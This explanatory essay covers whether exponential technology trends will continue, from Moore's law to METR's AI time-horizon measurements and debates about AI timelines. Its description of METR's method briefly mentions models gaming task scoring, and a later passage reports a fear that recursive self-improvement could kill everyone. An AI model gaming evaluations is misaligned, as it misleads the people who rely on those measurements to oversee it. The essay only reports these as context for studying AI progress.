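# Will exponential technology trends hold? How sceptics and boosters argue over the evidence, from Moore's law to AI timelines

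## What it means to extend a technology curve into the future

Extrapolation is one of the oldest ways to forecast a technology. A forecaster plots a measure, such as the price of a solar panel or the number of transistors on a chip, against time, finds that the points lie close to a simple line, and extends the line into the future. People have long argued over how far to trust the result. Much of that argument now concerns artificial intelligence (AI), where some measures of ability have risen very fast and predictions about jobs, research and even human survival depend on how much further they rise.

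An extrapolator argues that a trend will continue far enough to produce the disputed result. A sceptic doubts that the trend will go that far, or that it would produce that result if it did. To follow the argument, a reader needs some simple mathematics and a clear idea of what the AI curves plot.

### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in each equal period, as money does at a fixed rate of interest. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double, stays the same however large it becomes. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every period.

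| Periods elapsed | Value | Added in the last period | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 3.01 |

On an ordinary chart, the early values would lie flat along the bottom and the last ones would shoot upwards. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Each doubling then adds the same height (0.30 in the last column), and exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. Forecasters can easily extend this line with a ruler, but its steady slope makes it easy to miss how much growth they are predicting. The tenth doubling adds as much as the whole total before it.

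Many real quantities follow an S-curve, or sigmoid, instead. The share of households that own a telephone, for example, starts tiny and grows at first by a nearly constant factor, so the curve looks exponential. Later it reaches an inflection point, where growth begins to slow, and finally it levels off at a ceiling, which here cannot exceed 100 per cent. The first stretch alone could belong to either an exponential or an S-curve.

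### Trends, forecasts and laws

The most famous technology curve is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of the chipmaker Intel, saw the density of components on a chip doubling roughly every year and predicted that it would go on doing so, as The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* recounts. The more familiar version has a doubling every two years, or growth of about 40 per cent a year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use that version as the starting point for a general rule about the cost of a technology:

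p(t) = p₀e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the initial cost, t is time and μ is a constant rate, negative when the technology gets cheaper. The rate varies greatly between technologies. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980, halving roughly every six and a half years. The price of coal, after inflation, has moved up and down for 150 years with no long-term trend, and nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times as expensive over the period that Farmer and Lafond chart.

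Moore's law describes a regular change over time. Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 paper, the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. If that percentage is 20 and cumulative production doubles every two years, cost falls by about 10.6 per cent a year, and a chart of cost against time looks exactly like Moore's law. If production stops, cost stops falling under Wright's law but keeps falling at the same rate under Moore's law. Production grew steadily in most historical data, so the difference is hard to see. Farmer and Lafond report a 2013 comparison by Nagy and colleagues in which the two rules roughly tied for first place as forecasting tools.

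Arguments about technology curves often confuse trends, forecasts and laws. "Solar modules became about 10 per cent cheaper each year after 1980" is a trend, which anyone can check against past prices. "They will keep getting cheaper at that rate" is a forecast, and a useful forecast includes a probability. Using prices up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. A law in the strict sense would explain why the price must fall. Moore's law and Wright's law are laws only in name, because they summarise data without explaining it.

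The reasons behind a trend matter partly because they can help a forecaster see how it might end. Computing became faster and cheaper as transistors shrank, and anyone who knows that can ask how small a transistor can get. According to Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve*, Moore's law eventually ran into physical limits on energy dissipation at the atomic scale. Farmer and Lafond don't deny that each technology improves for its own reasons, but they claim that a forecaster can do reasonably well without knowing them.

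Extending the line involves a choice of method. One method fits a line through all the past points and treats any departure from it as temporary noise, so the next point should return to the line. Farmer and Lafond prefer a random walk with drift, which starts from the latest value and adds the average past rate of change for each year ahead. This method treats every surprise as permanent, so an unusually good year moves the whole forecast. Because surprises accumulate, the range of likely outcomes widens the further ahead one looks.

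### METR's time horizon

The AI curve that people argue about most comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Developers had long reported progress as test scores, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) explains that a bounded measure cannot show whether growth is exponential. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed a measure with no upper bound, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

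METR first measures how long tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable human time. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the results. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) counts about 230 tasks in about 80 families. They range from short software chores to research-engineering problems meant to take an expert about eight hours, and some are longer.

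Next come the models. METR gives each one a set of software tools and six separate attempts at every task, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for cases where the model gamed the scoring. For each model METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time for the task. In the notation of Ge and colleagues, slightly rearranged, it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time, h the model's horizon and β the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. This curve is itself S-shaped, which can confuse newcomers. It runs across task lengths for a single model and has no bearing on whether progress over the years will bend.

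Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. The fit to the original data was close, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current values, explains how to interpret the term "time horizon". A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long a model can work alone. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. For example, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

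Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists the values that made the chart famous. All the models in the table are OpenAI's except the last, which is Anthropic's Claude.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
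| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements. Gary Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* puts the model's time horizon at 16 hours. METR attached a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks, because when a model solves nearly all of them, they can't show its upper limit. The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.6, whose confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

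The doubling time depends on the starting year. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and thought the pace might have picked up since 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days counting from 2023 and 89 days counting from 2024. Lee's values allow a rough check. They rise from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 35 months later. That 180-fold increase is about 7.5 doublings, or one every 4.7 months (a little over 140 days).

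METR revised the measurement again on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It says some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that called for judgment than on coding.

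### A worked example: from twelve hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month. A working month is about 167 hours. To extend the trend from a 12-hour horizon to that point, divide the target by the present value and count the doublings:

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the time required. At 89 days per doubling, 3.8 doublings take about 338 days, or 11 months. At 207 days, close to the older seven-month rate, they take about 786 days, or 26 months. Counting from February 2026, that puts the date around January 2027 at the faster rate and around April 2028 at the slower one.

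The starting value is also uncertain. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, reaching a working month at the fast rate takes 15 months instead of 11; if it was 66 hours, it takes 4. The result also depends on the required reliability. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of 4 hours at 80% success. A working month is 5.4 doublings from there, or about 16 months at 89 days each, assuming that the 80% horizon doubles as quickly as the 50% one (METR finds the two trends very similar).

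If the starting value is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date shifts by one doubling time, however distant the target. An error in the doubling time accumulates with every doubling, so it dominates for remote targets. Extrapolators can take some comfort that the doubling time is the more robust of the two estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the gap between doubling times of 89 and 207 days comes mostly from the choice of period, and better human times would not settle whether the years before 2024 still belong in the sample.

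All of this arithmetic takes for granted that the line continues.

### Who argues, and over what

People who extrapolate a technology curve don't always want the outcome they predict. Some are boosters, who also promote the technology. According to Axios, the AI industry has staked trillions of dollars on ever-steeper curves, and its leaders believe that making the same kind of model bigger will keep improving it until it can improve itself. Others extrapolate the same curves and dread the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses METR's November 2026 finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. He writes that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) may be less than a year away. He thinks that if it comes that quickly it would probably kill everyone, and he raises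 the possibility of stopping the laboratories.

The sceptics are just as mixed, and many of them think AI already matters a good deal. Marcus calls Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, "a real advance". Naam is impressed by what current systems can do and praises the people who draw the charts he attacks. Ge and colleagues call the recent gains "undeniable" and consider continued exponential growth plausible, although they argue that the data support a plateau about as well. So a person's view of how useful AI is today is a poor guide to which side they take. The two sides disagree on four questions.

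A forecast depends partly on the shape of the curve fitted to the data. METR fits an exponential and sees no sign of slowing in its data. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's published time horizons and placed the inflection point in June 2025, which had already passed when they wrote.

An extrapolation also depends on how long the trend lasts. Nearly everyone accepts that no exponential lasts forever, so pointing out that every curve flattens settles very little. Axios asks the more useful question of how many doublings remain before a limit. The working-month prediction requires at least 3.8. A claim that machines will take over research altogether may require far more, so two people can agree that a limit exists but disagree about which of these predictions could come true before the trend reaches it.

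Sceptics and boosters also disagree about measurement. A trend can continue as predicted without bringing the expected result if it tracks something other than the ability in dispute. METR itself warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and Naam cites company data in which AI handles far shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests.

Sceptics and extrapolators also disagree about what counts as evidence about something that nobody has built yet. Farmer and Lafond rely on the record of many technologies and set aside each one's particular history. Ge and colleagues think that continued growth in AI depends on another breakthrough as large as training models to reason step by step, and that only knowledge of the field can tell whether to expect one. Other sceptics want a working result before they will discuss consequences. An extrapolator can reply that a forecast would be useless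 by then. The two sides also dispute whether the burden of proof falls on the person who says that a long-standing trend will stop or on the person who says that it will lead to something unprecedented.

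## The case for trusting the curve

Most extrapolators start from three premises, none of which requires exponential growth to last forever. People reliably underestimate exponential growth, so their feeling that a forecast is absurd is weak evidence against it. A trend can continue after the methods behind it run out, because people find new ones. And a curve gives forecasters a check on their own impressions, whereas those who start from the faults of today's systems easily assume that the faults will stay. If these premises are right, a long and steady trend deserves the benefit of the doubt for at least the next few doublings.

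### People underestimate exponential growth

In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski imagines a drop of water in Wembley Stadium that doubles in size every minute. The water fills the stadium in 46 minutes. Six minutes earlier, it takes up less than 2 per cent of the space, so a spectator judging by the water level would see no reason to leave.

Psychologists have studied this failure of intuition since 1975, when Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first well-known experiment. They showed people a series of yearly values such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, each about 2.7 times the one before, and asked for the value five years later. The correct answer is about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 per cent of participants gave less than half that, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

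The size of the error follows from a simple model, which Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, restated in 1978. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as though the factor were

αe^(βb)

where α is about 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. In other words, people do multiply, but they take in less than a fifth of the exponent. With b = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.2, the factor falls from 2.7 to 1.2, and the five-year forecast comes out at about 400 instead of 22,000. Asking people to go forward one year at a time made no difference, because they used the same small multiplier at every step.

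More data didn't help either. Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven numbers from the same curve, with 20 seconds for each problem. Students who saw three numbers gave answers roughly three times as high as those who saw seven. Closely spaced points differ less from one another, so the growth looks slower. The students with three points were no better at perceiving the growth rate, but they were more willing to name a large number. An extrapolator might see the same effect in AI, where companies release new models every few months and each one seems only slightly better than the last. That is a guess, though, since the students looked at numbers, not products.

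How well people judge exponential growth depends a good deal on how it is presented. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) found that people judged falling series much better than rising ones, and about a quarter of those who saw falling numbers extrapolated them correctly. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people on scatterplots and found that they extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves. Both a logarithmic scale and mathematical knowledge reduced the error. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) found a much smaller bias when growth was stated as a doubling time.

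The bias is also linked to costly financial behaviour outside the laboratory. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) used American household surveys that asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Suppose the answer is $1,200. Many people would call that 20 per cent, but the borrower pays off part of the debt every month, so the true annual rate is about 35 per cent. Households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other differences. This correlation can't prove that the bias caused the debt.

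The Covid-19 pandemic let researchers test the bias on a widely followed curve. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies with American participants in the second half of March 2020. In the first, people guessed the number of US cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent. So they knew that the outbreak was serious, but they thought its growth was close to linear.

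In the second study, some participants read a note explaining that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses followed the real curve more closely, and they supported social distancing more strongly. In the third, everyone was told the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the total 15 days ahead. Half of them worked up to the answer in three-day steps, and their forecasts were 173 per cent higher than the other half's. Steps had not helped in the 1975 experiment, but people there had to work out the growth rate themselves. In this study they were given it, and each step matched one doubling.

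Even so, the bias didn't disappear with practice. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) describes an experiment during the pandemic in which 122 people each judged 20 charts of epidemic growth. They still greatly underestimated the growth, especially on ordinary scales and at later stages of an outbreak.

Extrapolators can fairly cite these experiments against anyone who rejects a forecast because the final number sounds ridiculous, but the experiments don't show that any real trend will continue. The students in the 1978 experiment had to say what would happen "provided that the process goes on uninhibited", and sceptics about AI dispute that condition. The bias is also a poor explanation for informed scepticism. Ge and colleagues found their inflection point by fitting an equation to the data, and anyone who reads METR's chart sees the trend on a logarithmic scale, which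 reduced the error in these studies.

### Trends that outlast their explanations

Anyone who extrapolates a trend therefore needs a reason to expect it to continue. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, gave the classic one in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy with twentieth-century computing machines. The line kept rising through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. Kurzweil argued that each technology improves exponentially until it exhausts its potential, and that engineers then move to a new one, which continues the growth.

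He also argued that the growth itself speeds up, because people use each generation of tools to build the next. By his count, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. This is a much stronger claim than that the trend will continue, and someone who extrapolates the trend can accept that new technologies take over from old ones without accepting that growth speeds up.

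A series of S-curves can add up to an exponential trend. Suppose each method improves performance tenfold before it levels off, and a successor takes over every six years. A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, so over the long run performance doubles about every 1.8 years. If one successor in five arrives three years late, the average doubling time rises only to about 2 years. The trend would end if a successor never came, and this calculation can't show how often that happens.

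Kurzweil's evidence comes from one exceptionally successful technology. No comparable series of new technologies has made coal steadily cheaper. It's also easier to divide a technology's history into stages in hindsight than to predict the next stage.

Extrapolators in online debates about AI often make a more modest argument. They point out that people who predict from causes usually list the drivers of progress they know about, see an obstacle to each, and conclude that progress will slow. But the list is nearly always incomplete, in part because nobody can include a method that hasn't been discovered yet. Some of the listed drivers also result from a broader force, such as the money to be made from a better product, which will lead people to look for another method if the first one stops working. So forecasts that the curve would simply continue have often been more accurate than forecasts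 based on causes, even when the extrapolators were wrong about the causes.

Ge and colleagues object that further growth needs another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. An extrapolator can reply that a forecaster in 2023, with a chart like METR's and no idea that reasoning models were coming, would have made a more accurate forecast by extending the line than by asking how far the methods of 2023 could go.

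Critics of this view ask why each new method should arrive exactly when the old one reaches its limit. A series of S-curves could have long flat stretches, and funding and enthusiasm for AI collapsed during two "winters", roughly from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000. Extrapolators answer that the winters barely show on a chart of how well computers played chess. Faster hardware kept improving chess programs regardless of what investors thought of AI, so a field's funding and popularity can be a bad guide to progress in one ability.

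A better objection concerns how much weight the curve should get. Someone who extrapolated Spain's economic growth in 2009 would have badly misjudged the next ten years, and a rule that works for computer chips may fail for national economies. Anyone who says that extrapolation often works therefore has to say for which kinds of trend. Systematic tests on past technologies can help with that, as can Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The modest argument by itself supports giving the continued line substantial weight, but not assuming that progress will keep to it.

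### Schrittwieser's essay and its predictions

The best-known recent statement of the case is *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, which Julian Schrittwieser published in September 2025. Schrittwieser works at Anthropic and earlier helped build AlphaZero and MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing systems. He is a booster with a stake in the outcome, but he made predictions with dates, which many people on both sides avoid doing.

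Schrittwieser objects to how commentators judge AI. They see a model make mistakes when programming and conclude that AI will never do it properly, though a few years earlier no AI could have attempted it. Or they compare two successive models in conversation, notice little difference, and announce that progress has stopped. He likens this to the early weeks of Covid-19, when most politicians and journalists still treated a global pandemic as a remote possibility, even though the growth in cases already showed that one was coming.

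He replaced those impressions with two sets of measurements, METR's time horizon and OpenAI's GDPval. GDPval is a collection of work tasks from 44 occupations, in which professionals compare a model's output with a human expert's without knowing which is which. He found that the best models were already close to the experts on GDPval. He based three predictions on the two sets of measurements.

| Prediction | Due | How it stands |
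|---|---|---|
| Models can work autonomously for a full day of eight working hours | Mid-2026 | Early on METR's 50% measure; missed at 80% success |
| At least one model matches human experts across many industries | End of 2026 | Met on GDPval, by OpenAI's account; disputed outside it |
| Models frequently outperform experts on many tasks | End of 2027 | Open |

The date in Schrittwieser's first prediction is close to what the old trend gives, with the horizon doubling every seven months. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about three hours. Reaching eight hours would take another 1.4 doublings, or about ten months, which gives June 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, so the forecast was too cautious by the measure Schrittwieser used. METR's interval for that model went down to 5 hours, but Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon makes this conclusion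 more secure.

It is less clear whether the prediction came true in the ordinary sense of its words. Few employers would say that a worker can be left alone for a day if half of the worker's day-long jobs fail. At an 80% success rate, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was only 4 hours. Schrittwieser's wording also wrongly equates METR's horizon with the time a model can work unsupervised.

Whether the second prediction has come true depends even more on the test. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 model beat or tied with professionals in about 71 per cent of GDPval comparisons. That meets the prediction's threshold a year early, but OpenAI built the test and ran it on its own model. Each task also comes with its instructions and files already prepared, while much of an expert's work is deciding what the task is. In November 2026 METR found that models did worse where a task called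 for judgment, which is a reason not to count this prediction as plainly fulfilled.

Still, a reader who trusted the curve in September 2025 would have predicted the following year more accurately than one who trusted the commentators Schrittwieser complained about. But a year is a short test, covering fewer than three doublings at the pace he assumed.

### Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude

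Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more ambitious forecast in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued it was "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. To reach this forecast, he added up everything that makes models better, measuring each improvement in factors of ten.

He began with the computing power used to train developers' leading models, which had grown by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. He then added gains in algorithmic efficiency, which achieve the same result with less computing, and put these at about another half an order of magnitude a year. He called the combination effective compute and estimated that it rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He expected it to rise by another 3 to 6 in the following four years, with a best guess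 of about 5, or a factor of 100,000.

He called the last factor "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or time to think before it answers. He didn't give a firm number for their effect, but expected them to turn chatbots into something closer to a remote colleague.

To show what orders of magnitude more effective compute mean for ability, Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He argued that another increase of similar size should bring a similar jump in ability, from the high-school student to the expert.

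The method has worked better for the inputs than for that last conversion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 25 times as much training compute as GPT-4. That is 1.4 orders of magnitude in a little over two years, slightly faster than Aschenbrenner's rate. His emphasis on unhobbling also looks good. He had singled out giving models time to think as a large untapped gain, and OpenAI showed its first reasoning model three months after his essay appeared.

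But the gains didn't come in the proportions that a simple count suggests. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, struck many users as a modest improvement on GPT-4, while reasoning models trained from smaller bases made large advances in mathematics and programming. The ability gained from an order of magnitude seems to depend on where it is applied. And no test can establish that a model has gone from a high-school student to an expert, because models that solve expert problems still fail at things a child can do. The forecast of an AI researcher runs to the end of 2027 and remains open, but by late 2026 it was much less eccentric than it had seemed to many readers in 2024.

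### How far the Covid analogy goes

Schrittwieser's comparison is fair to the people who raised the alarm in early 2020. According to Lammers and colleagues, known US infections rose from a few dozen to 200,000 during March, or about twelve doublings. Near the end of that month, one in four Americans still opposed social distancing. Anyone who extended the curve at the start of March would have been closer to the truth than a commentator who looked only at the few dozen cases.

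The same extrapolation would have failed in April. If cases had kept doubling every three days, the 200,000 at the end of March would have become 205 million by the end of April. The United States actually had a little over a million confirmed cases by then, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of nearly 200, only a month after it had worked well.

Epidemiologists knew that this would happen, because they had more than a curve. They knew that infected people infect others, which is why an epidemic starts exponentially, and the same mechanism tells them when growth must stop. In the simplest version, each case leads to

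R = R₀ × s × c

new cases, where R₀ is the number in a population with no immunity and normal contact, s is the share of people still susceptible, and c is the amount of contact as a share of normal. An epidemic grows while R is above 1. If R₀ is 2, growth ends once half the population is immune, or once people halve their contacts. In spring 2020 people in many countries cut their contacts long before immunity could have done the work. Cases rose again when contact resumed and when more transmissible variants appeared.

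Kucharski adds that people who don't grasp exponential growth underestimate an epidemic at first and later underestimate how much control measures achieve. Careless extrapolation can mislead because a small change in the growth rate compounds just as the growth did. The Ebola outbreak in West Africa shows how large the effect can be. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that, without further action, Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million cases by the following January. The whole epidemic ended with fewer than 29,000 reported cases.

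AI forecasters have nothing as well established as the equation for R. Aschenbrenner's sum is an attempt at a causal account, but it doesn't show at what point more computing stops bringing more ability. The analogy therefore supports forecasts a few doublings ahead and warnings not to wait for the effects to become obvious, but it gives much weaker support to forecasts that depend on ten more doublings.

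The two cases also differ in how people respond to the forecast. A frightening projection of Covid cases led people to stay at home, which helped to prove it wrong. A projection of rapid AI progress can help to make itself true by attracting investment in the next, larger model. It can also alarm people into trying to stop the laboratories, as Mowshowitz has suggested, and then the forecast would fail for much the same reason as the one for April 2020.

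## The case for doubt: trends need causes, and causes can run out

The extrapolation of Covid cases failed in April 2020 because people had stopped meeting one another. Sceptics think every trend depends on underlying conditions, and that nobody can say how long the trend will last without knowing what those conditions are. Part of their case is philosophical, about what a trend can be evidence for. The rest is about AI, whose progress has relied on inputs that can't keep growing at their present rate.

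### Popper's distinction between trends and laws

The philosopher Karl Popper made the classic argument in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957. He attacked historicism, the belief that history follows laws of development that let us predict the future. For Popper, a scientific prediction combines a universal law with a statement of the particular conditions. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes his example. If every thread of a certain kind breaks under more than one pound, and someone hangs two pounds from such a thread, it will break.

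"Computing has become cheaper for a century" describes a single stretch of history, so it is not a law of that sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a trend can't support an unconditional prediction, because it may change or reverse when the conditions that produced it change. Marx, for example, saw a tendency for societies to accumulate means of production, but Popper doubted that this would continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He accused historicists of a poverty of imagination because they never tried to picture the circumstances in which their favourite trend would disappear.

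Popper accepted that some trends have explanations and that it can be useful to observe them. He also noted that the conditions behind a trend may themselves be trends. This is the case in AI, where models have improved while the computing power used to train them has grown, and that growth depends on other conditions.

His other argument is that the future depends partly on what people will discover, and that nobody can know a discovery before making it. So neither extrapolators nor sceptics can know in advance whether a new method will arrive when the present one is exhausted.

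### Deutsch and the wizard

The physicist David Deutsch sets a stricter standard in his TED talk *A new way to explain explanation* (2009). He argues that progress comes from explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that if their details were changed, they would no longer account for the facts. The ancient Greeks attributed winter to the sadness of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter Persephone had to return to the underworld each year. That story is easy to vary, because Persephone could just as well have escaped and come back every spring for revenge. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted. This requires the two hemispheres to have opposite seasons, and if they didn't, no small adjustment could make the explanation fit.

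Deutsch said that anyone who projects a statistical trend without a hard-to-vary account of its cause is telling you that "a wizard did it". *Book Review*, an online essay about his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, repeats an example. On 31 December 1999, someone born in the twentieth century had only seen years that began with 19, but she didn't expect the next one to. Her knowledge of how the calendar worked outweighed any number of past observations.

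Kurzweil's explanation, that new computing technologies replace old ones, does badly by this standard. It would fit a doubling every year or every five years, and even a ten-year gap between technologies. The epidemic equation in the Covid case is much harder to vary.

### Bouchard's sandwich chain

In May 2026 Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of short AI timelines, used Deutsch's objection against people who treat AI companies' revenue as evidence that AGI is near. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion, a factor of 300 in about three years. Another three years at that pace would bring it to $9 trillion, and three more to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times what the world now produces in a year.

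An extrapolator might answer that AGI would make such figures possible. Bouchard called this circular, since the revenue is supposed to be the evidence for AGI, and drew a comparison with Jersey Mike's Subs, an American sandwich chain whose sales grew from $2.68 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2025. If that growth continued long enough, the chain would become larger than the American economy, and only something like AGI could explain how, but nobody takes its sales growth as evidence that it is about to invent AGI.

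The chain would reach the size of the American economy in about 60 years, not the 30 that Bouchard gave, and the figures are sales at all its restaurants, most of which belong to franchisees. Bouchard's logical point still holds, and the company's accounts strengthen it because they show a cause of the growth and a limit to it. According to Restaurant Dive, the number of stores has grown by 13 per cent a year since 2006, and the company sees room for 15,000 worldwide. Quartr's *Jersey Mike's Subs (JMKE) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) counts 3,378 stores. At 13 per cent a year, the chain would reach 15,000 in about 12 years. The number of stores is now growing at only 8 per cent, so a forecaster who knew the cause would already expect slower growth than the historical trend.

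The comparison is weaker because AI revenue has no limit that anyone can identify in this way. A more careful extrapolator than the one Bouchard attacked also doesn't need revenue to reach $2.7 quadrillion. One participant in the same debate suggested that $1 trillion to $3 trillion a year, still growing strongly, would be fairly strong evidence of AGI or something equally transformative. Reaching that from $30 billion takes between five and seven doublings. Reuters reported, from an unnamed source, that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July, so the first doubling took only a few months. Bouchard had said the trend gave no reason to expect the later ones, and offered to bet on it.

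### Can a regularity be evidence before anyone explains it?

Deutsch's standard seems too strict if it forbids all prediction from unexplained patterns. Babylonian astronomers used an 18-year cycle to predict eclipses without knowing what caused eclipses. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. A gambler who sees a die land on six 30 times in a row should bet on six, even without knowing how the die is loaded. A pattern that would be very unlikely by chance is evidence of some cause, and a cause that has operated so far will often continue to operate.

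Popper argued that astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, and that human society is none of these. A gambler can also be confident of the odds only if nobody switches the die. AI forecasters have just one history to study, whereas doctors could observe aspirin's effects in millions of patients.

Popper's objection to learning from a unique process applies less easily when an extrapolator draws on many trends. Farmer and Lafond tested a single forecasting rule on many technologies, so a forecast that one trend will continue can rest on how such trends usually behave. Sceptics can still ask whether AI belongs in the same class as solar panels and computer chips.

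The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Most extrapolators accept that a trend depends on conditions and will end when they do, and Popper accepted that trends have practical value. They disagree about what to believe when some of the conditions are unknown. Jordan's *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963), which follows Popper, concludes that forecasts from trends are unreliable because we can never be certain that we have considered every condition, and so can't tell how long a trend will last. But that uncertainty gives no reason to expect the trend to stop next year, and a sceptic who predicts that it will has to name a condition that is about to fail.

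### Kurzweil's early critics

Several critics responded to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected that by 2045 machine intelligence would improve so fast that it transformed human life beyond recognition, a point he calls the singularity. The physicist Theodore Modis replied that growth that looks exponential usually turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, a student essay from Stanford, mentions two of Modis's examples, world population and oil production. It adds that Gordon Moore said in 2005 that his own prediction couldn't hold indefinitely.

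Kurzweil's theory already allowed for S-curves in single technologies, and American oil production gives it some support. Production peaked in 1970 and declined for decades, but hydraulic fracturing later took it past the old record. Modis's examples show that ceilings are common, but not where the ceiling for computing or AI is.

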